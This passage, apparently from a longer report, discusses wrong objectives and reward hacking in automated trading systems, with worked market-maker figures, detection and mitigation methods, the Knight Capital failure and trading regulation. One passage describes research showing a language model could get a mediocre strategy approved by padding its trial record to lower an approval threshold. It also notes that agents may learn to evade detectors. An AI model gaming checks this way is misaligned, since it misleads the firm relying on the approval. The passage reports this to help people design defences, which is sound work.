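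| Task and error in the reward | Average difference (Jensen–Shannon) | Average difference (Hellinger) | Range of differences (Hellinger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, too small an area | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, speed in place of commute | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, political cost omitted | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

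Every detector did poorly on at least one task. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, and one of the researchers labelled them all, so small differences between detectors may mean little. A trading firm could still use the idea by running a new system beside the old one on live prices, without sending the new system's orders. Staff could then examine the moments when the two disagree most, though some of those disagreements will be improvements.

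Pan and colleagues warn that an agent trained against a detector may learn to evade it. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) shows how a similar problem could arise when a language model searches for trading strategies. The model proposes, backtests and revises strategies, and the software accepts only those whose Sharpe ratio exceeds a bar like SR₀. The software recalculates the bar after every trial from the number of trials and the spread of their scores.

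Running more trials raises the score a strategy must beat, but trials with average scores also narrow the spread of scores, which lowers this threshold by more. If a search adds 50 trials that score exactly the average to an existing 50, the threshold falls by about 22%. The model could get a mediocre strategy accepted by adding near-copies of average strategies to the record. Gençay proposes fixing a minimum spread in advance, or never letting the threshold fall.

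Of 53 searches of 100 candidates each, 37 used an approval bar and together approved only one strategy, while the 16 without a bar each reported one. No group of searches produced strategies with a Sharpe ratio distinguishable from zero on new data, so the bar mostly prevented false claims. Gençay derived the loophole mathematically and reproduced it in a controlled test, which is weaker evidence than finding a model that used it on its own to make money or win approval.

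### Separating the four causes

A firm that has lost money can use these measures to distinguish a wrong objective from a wrong forecast, an incapable system and a software fault. It makes sense to start with the software, because a fault can corrupt the evidence for everything else. For the market maker that lost $20,000 in a day, the sequence would be:

1. Compare the quotes the system chose with those the exchange received. If the system chose 6 cents and the exchange received zero, the cause is a software fault. Replaying the day through separately written code can catch errors in the calculation itself.
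2. Check the system's score on its own objective. If it scored well while losing money, the objective is the main suspect. Attribution should then show that the money went on narrow quotes and not on an unlucky price move.
3. Compare its forecasts with what happened. If it expected costs of 2 cents a share and markouts and fees put them at 11, the forecast was wrong. One bad day could be bad luck, so the firm should look for the same error on other days.
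4. Replay the day with correct forecasts. If the system still chooses badly by its own objective, or chooses well but updates its quotes too late, it is incapable. A simple rule that does better on the same data is a useful comparison.
5. Make a small randomized change to the proxy, even if an earlier step found a problem, because there may be more than one. If the proxy rises and profit falls, the objective needs correcting too.

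The firm can separate forecast errors from deliberate overbidding only if it recorded the estimate and any add-on separately. Suppose a firm estimates that a house will bring $400,000 on resale after all costs, adds $20,000 to its offer to win more houses, and pays $420,000. The resale brings $404,000 after costs. The estimate was $4,000 too low, and the add-on turned a $4,000 gain into a $16,000 loss. If the firm recorded only the purchase price, it would probably conclude that its forecast had been $16,000 too high. Complaints from staff, like those at Zillow, can help the firm locate the problem months before the resale.

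## How objectives and limits are corrected

A firm that has traced its losses to a wrong objective can rewrite the objective, limit how far the system optimizes it, or forbid some actions outright. Rewriting deals with the cause, but the firm has to estimate its costs. Limits require less knowledge and reduce the damage from software faults, though a system can stay within every limit and still lose money.

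### Putting the costs into the target

The most direct correction is to score the system on net profit:

net profit = revenue − fees − adverse selection and price impact − a charge for inventory and risk.

In the market-maker example, let c be the total cost per share, in cents. At a half-spread of s cents, the firm earns s − c cents on each of (1,000 − 100s) thousand shares, so its profit is highest at s = 5 + c/2. Given the true cost of 2 cents, the system quotes a half-spread of 6 cents. The table shows the results if the firm gives the system a different cost estimate.

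| Estimated cost (cents) | Half-spread chosen (cents) | Profit the system expects | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | $25,000 | $15,000 |
| 1 | 5.5 | $20,250 | $15,750 |
| 2 | 6 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 4 | 7 | $9,000 | $15,000 |
| 6 | 8 | $4,000 | $12,000 |

Each cent of error in the estimated cost moves the half-spread by half a cent. The firm loses $250 a day times the square of the error in cents, so small errors cost little. A volume target sets the half-spread to zero, the same result as estimating the cost at −10 cents when it is actually 2 cents. That 12-cent error costs the firm $36,000 a day, so even a rough estimate of costs is much better than leaving them out.

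Overestimates of the cost may last longer than underestimates. A firm that expected a profit of $25,000 and got $15,000 will look for the reason, but one that expected $9,000 and got $15,000 may be too satisfied to investigate. The firm also has to update its estimate as the market changes. A system with an up-to-date estimate would have stopped quoting on the day when informed traders raised the cost to 11 cents.

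By charging for risk, a firm deliberately accepts lower expected profit. If it adds 1 cent a share for inventory risk, the half-spread widens to 6.5 cents, volume falls by an eighth and expected profit drops by $250 a day. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how averse the firm is to risk, as with the inventory penalties for reinforcement-learning market makers. Decision-focused learning likewise includes costs when training forecasts.

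### Weaker rewards for distorted measures

Sometimes a firm can't measure net profit soon enough to reward anyone for it. Economists have studied this problem in employment contracts. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmström and Milgrom consider an employee who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. A strong reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, so a fixed wage can be better. Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) shows that how strong a reward should be depends on how closely an action's effect on the measure matches its effect on the firm's value.

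A simple version has two activities. A unit of effort on them adds f₁ or f₂ to the firm's profit and g₁ or g₂ to the measure. The employee's cost of effort is half the sum of the squared amounts, and the firm pays b for each unit of the measure. The best rate is

b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂² + k × noise variance),

where k is the employee's aversion to risk.

Suppose a trader can find new customers or trade back and forth with other dealers. Each unit of effort on either activity adds 2 to volume, but only effort spent finding customers adds to profit, also by 2 per unit. Without noise, the best rate of pay per unit of volume is 4/8, or a half. At that rate, the trader puts one unit of effort into each activity, producing a profit of 2 at an effort cost of 1. At a rate of 1, the trader puts two units into each. Profit and the cost of effort both rise to 4, leaving no surplus for the firm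 and the trader to share. If each unit of effort on back-and-forth trading also reduced profit by 2, the best rate would be zero.

The formula applies to people, such as a trading desk's manager or the outside traders who farm an exchange's rewards. It doesn't carry over directly to software, which doesn't weigh reward against effort, so halving every reward leaves a program's best policy unchanged. To weaken a program's incentive, the firm has to reduce the proxy's weight relative to other terms in the objective or limit the optimization.

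### Stopping early

In theory, limited optimization can work better than full optimization even when the objective stays wrong. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove for an abstract model that restricting a system's capability by the right amount avoids disaster and still produces valuable results, but in practice the problem is finding that amount.

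Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule for when to stop training. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The proxy and the true reward each have a direction in which changing these frequencies raises them fastest, and the angle θ between the two directions measures how much the proxy and the true reward differ. Training first follows the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if θ is below 90 degrees. But frequencies can't fall below zero, so training reaches a boundary and has to turn. The true reward may fall as training continues along the boundary.

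Suppose the next step is at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The true reward could fall if φ and θ add up to more than 90 degrees. The rule is therefore to stop when

proxy gain from the next step / size of the change in policy < sin θ × the steepest possible rate of gain.

If θ is at most 30 degrees, training stops once the proxy is rising at less than half the steepest rate.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule on small grid worlds and randomly generated decision problems, not on trading. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops optimization as soon as any possible true reward within the angle could fall, even if most would still rise.

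The firm also has to know an upper limit for θ, which it could easily get wrong in the market-maker example. For a single choice like the half-spread, the cosine of the angle is the correlation between proxy and profit across the available settings. The angle between volume and profit is about 17 degrees if the software can choose only 6, 7, 8 or 9 cents, but about 140 degrees if it can choose any whole number of cents from 0 to 9. An analyst who calculated 17 degrees from old records and then let the software quote any half-spread would have little protection. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if the θ used is too small, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

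### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another method penalizes a system for departing from a policy the firm already trusts. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the idea that designers choose a proxy because it goes along with the true reward under ordinary behaviour. They require a positive correlation, r, between the two under the trusted policy, and they say reward hacking has occurred when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under that policy. The system then maximizes

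proxy reward − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the trusted policy. The last term, χ², is the average, over the new policy's choices, of the new frequency of each choice divided by its old frequency, minus 1. It grows quickly when the new policy often does what the trusted one seldom did, and it is infinite for anything the trusted one never did.

Suppose the market maker has quoted half-spreads of 6, 7, 8 and 9 cents equally often. Its volume averaged 250,000 shares a day, with a standard deviation of about 112,000, and the correlation between volume and expected profit is 0.96. Always quoting 6 cents adds 150,000 shares a day to average volume. It also makes that quote four times as frequent, so χ² is 3 and the penalty is about 55,000 shares. The added volume exceeds the penalty, and 6 cents scores best overall. The method's theorem guarantees that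 expected profit rises by at least $3,100 a day, and the actual rise is $3,500. The penalty rules out a half-spread of zero because the old policy never used it.

The method doesn't always find the best setting. If the old policy had also quoted 5 cents, the new one would quote 5 cents about 70% of the time and 6 cents the rest. It would earn $15,300 a day, which is more than the old average of $13,000 but less than the $16,000 it would earn by always quoting 6 cents. If the market maker had only quoted 5 cents or less, volume and profit would be negatively correlated, so volume wouldn't qualify as a proxy.

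Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on versions of three tasks from Pan and colleagues, and also on a language model and a grid world. In the insulin task, their proxy put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health. The table gives the true reward, and numbers closer to zero are better.

| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
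| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

In the traffic and insulin tasks, the penalized system achieved more than 80% of the improvement possible with the true reward. In the pandemic task it achieved only 11%, perhaps because a good response looked very different from the trusted one. These figures use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A firm that can't observe the true reward would have to rely on the formula, and would need to estimate r from noisy profit data.

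Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but they usually compare only the actions the two policies would take in a given situation. Laidlaw and colleagues also compare how often each policy ends up in each situation. This matters when small changes accumulate. A market maker that buys 100 more shares than it sells every minute hardly differs from a balanced one at any moment, but after a 390-minute trading day it holds 39,000 extra shares. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, penalizing only differences in actions brought no real improvement over the trusted policy. None of the tests involved trading, where a change in the market may also make the trusted policy unsafe.

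### Discounting uncertain rewards

A system can also give less weight to rewards that it has reason to doubt. In the method that Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes, several models estimate the value of each action and several people rate its reward. The system then ranks actions by

average value / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)),

where σₘ is the disagreement among the models, σₕ is the disagreement among the people, and the firm chooses λ, α and β.

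With λ at 1 and the other two weights at 0.5, an action worth 10 scores 5 if both disagreements are 1, while an action worth 20 scores 4 if both are 4. The system therefore prefers the smaller but more certain gain.

The formula mishandles losses. An expected loss of 10 scores −10 if everyone agrees on it but −2 if both disagreements are 4, so the system would choose the uncertain loss. Trade-R1's reward avoided a similar flaw by treating gains and losses differently.

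The method also assumes that the reward is most wrong where disagreement is greatest. A volume target violates this assumption. The models and people would agree exactly on the number of shares traded, so the method would not limit the system's pursuit of volume.

Singha reports that discounting reduced visits to misleading high-reward squares in a grid world by 93.6%. But the human raters were simulated, and Singha programmed one of them to rate exactly those squares erratically, so the test assumed that ratings are erratic where rewards mislead. In the smallest grid, the agent's true return was still −4.0, compared with −19.8 for an ordinary agent. Other tests used simulated walking robots, and none involved trading.

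### Guardrail metrics

A guardrail metric is a second measure that must stay within set bounds while the system raises the main one. It works even when the firm can't combine the two measures into a single objective, but the result depends heavily on the bound. If the market maker maximizes volume without losing money per share, it will quote 2 cents and earn nothing. If it must earn at least 4 cents a share after costs, it will quote 6 cents and earn $16,000 a day. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that constraints move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints.

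Maximizing profit subject to a minimum volume is usually safer. A minimum of 500,000 shares a day forces the half-spread down to 5 cents, which costs the firm $1,000 a day in profit. A firm that needs the volume to keep its customers may accept that, but it should recalculate when conditions change. If its costs rose to 4 cents a share, the same minimum would reduce profit by $4,000 a day.

A guardrail also has to restrict the behavior that causes the loss, which here is quoting too narrow a spread. A minimum half-spread of 4 cents turns the volume-maximizing system's daily loss into a profit of $12,000. A maximum of 600,000 shares, the volume at 4 cents, does not guarantee that profit, because half-spreads of 4 cents and zero then score equally under the system's objective. The system could quote a half-spread of zero, reach the maximum partway through the day and lose $12,000.

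Loss limits are poor at catching a wrong objective. Suppose the firm shuts the system down after any day with a loss of more than $100,000. With the daily standard deviation of $80,000 assumed earlier and a normal distribution, a system earning $16,000 a day on average would break the limit on about 7% of days, and one losing $20,000 a day on about 16%. One shutdown is therefore weak evidence of which system the firm has. A limit of $300,000 would almost never stop either system. Loss limits are much better suited to sudden, very large losses.

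### Knight Capital

One such loss occurred on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had installed new code on the router that split customers' orders into smaller ones, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. In 2005, Knight had moved the part of the program that counted completed shares, so Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was full.

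When the market opened, the server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of some stocks and owing $3.15 billion of others, and lost more than $460 million.

Knight's failure was a software fault, so improving the router's objective of filling customers' orders would not have helped. A second technician could have caught the missing code. Before the market opened, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

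An automatically enforced limit would have stopped Knight's unwanted trading even if nobody understood the fault. The positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic stop enforced it. Knight's main monitoring tool relied on people watching it, didn't display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had automatic shutdowns based on profit and loss, but only for some strategies in one trading group.

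The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. A limit of $2 million might have been too tight for an account that also held positions from other sources. But if Knight had blocked new orders once the positions reached $100 million, the growth would have stopped after about 40 seconds. At the same ratio of loss to position, Knight would have lost around $7 million.

### What the rules would catch

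Knight agreed to pay $12 million for breaking Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, according to NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The rule requires brokers with direct access to stock exchanges to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, look wrong in price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Brokers must also review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify the controls.

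The European Union's equivalent, RTS 6, is part of the rules under its main financial markets law, MiFID II. It requires firms to test their algorithms, limit the price, size and number of orders, be able to cancel all their orders at once, and assess their own compliance every year. Britain kept a version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), assessed how well trading firms were following it in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance* reports that the regulator examined ten firms and found better governance than in 2018, but material weaknesses in compliance oversight, testing and surveillance for market abuse. The FCA used attestations to make sure two firms improved, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

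The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), issued a briefing in February to make national supervision of algorithmic trading more consistent. It covers order controls, governance, testing and outsourcing, and touches on artificial intelligence. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that the briefing isn't binding.

These rules mainly protect other traders and the firm's ability to pay them. A regulator has little reason to care whether a solvent firm earns as much as it could. For example, a market maker that quotes a half-spread of zero earns nothing from the spread, but it still sends valid orders at reasonable prices, and its software does what the engineers intended.

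US guidance on model risk comes closer to addressing the problem. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. It recommends that a bank start by clearly stating a model's purpose, have independent experts challenge the model, and compare its output with real outcomes in light of its objectives and business use. A reviewer who followed this advice could find that a model was accurate but unprofitable.

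| Duty | Whom it mainly protects | Would it catch a volume target? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and credit limits | The firm and those it trades with | Only if losses are large and fast |
| Checks on price, size and duplicates | The market | No, the orders are valid |
| Surveillance for market abuse | Other traders | Only if the system trades with itself or manipulates prices |
| Testing before use | The market and the firm | Only if the test measures profit |
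| Comparing outcomes with business use | The firm | Yes, if the stated purpose is profit |

Model risk management is the duty most likely to catch a bad objective, but it has the weakest legal force. The revised interagency guidance on it is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover a language model that trades by itself. It also excludes rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it, which might include an instruction to sell 9% of market volume. The regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones, according to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance*.

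### When people override the system

Staff can correct a system when they know something its objective leaves out. A trader who hears that a company is about to announce bad news can widen the quotes before the losses appear in the data. At Knight, staff who saw the positions growing could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause. Instead, they tried to repair it while it was still trading by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers then started running Power Peg too, which made the problem worse. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

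An override can also introduce a bad objective that the software didn't have. At Zillow, managers raised offers above the system's prices to meet a purchase target. Suppose the market maker's software maximizes net profit and quotes 6 cents, but a manager can change the quote. The manager earns 5% of the desk's profit plus a tenth of a cent per share traded.

| Half-spread | Firm's profit per day | Manager's share of profit | Manager's volume bonus | Manager's total |
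|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cents | $16,000 | $800 | $400 | $1,200 |
| 5 cents | $15,000 | $750 | $500 | $1,250 |

The manager gains $50 a day by narrowing the quote, and the firm loses $1,000. The bonus is large compared with the manager's small share of profit, even though it looks tiny. It has the same effect on the quote as a bonus of 2 cents a share in the software's own objective.

According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, European regulators treat trading as algorithmic even when people intervene, as long as a program sets any part of the order other than where to send it, so adding a manager doesn't exempt a firm from the rules. A firm can let any trader widen a quote or stop the system, but require approval from someone with no volume target before anyone narrows a quote. If it also records each override, it can identify a manager who nearly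 always narrows quotes and is probably trying to increase volume.
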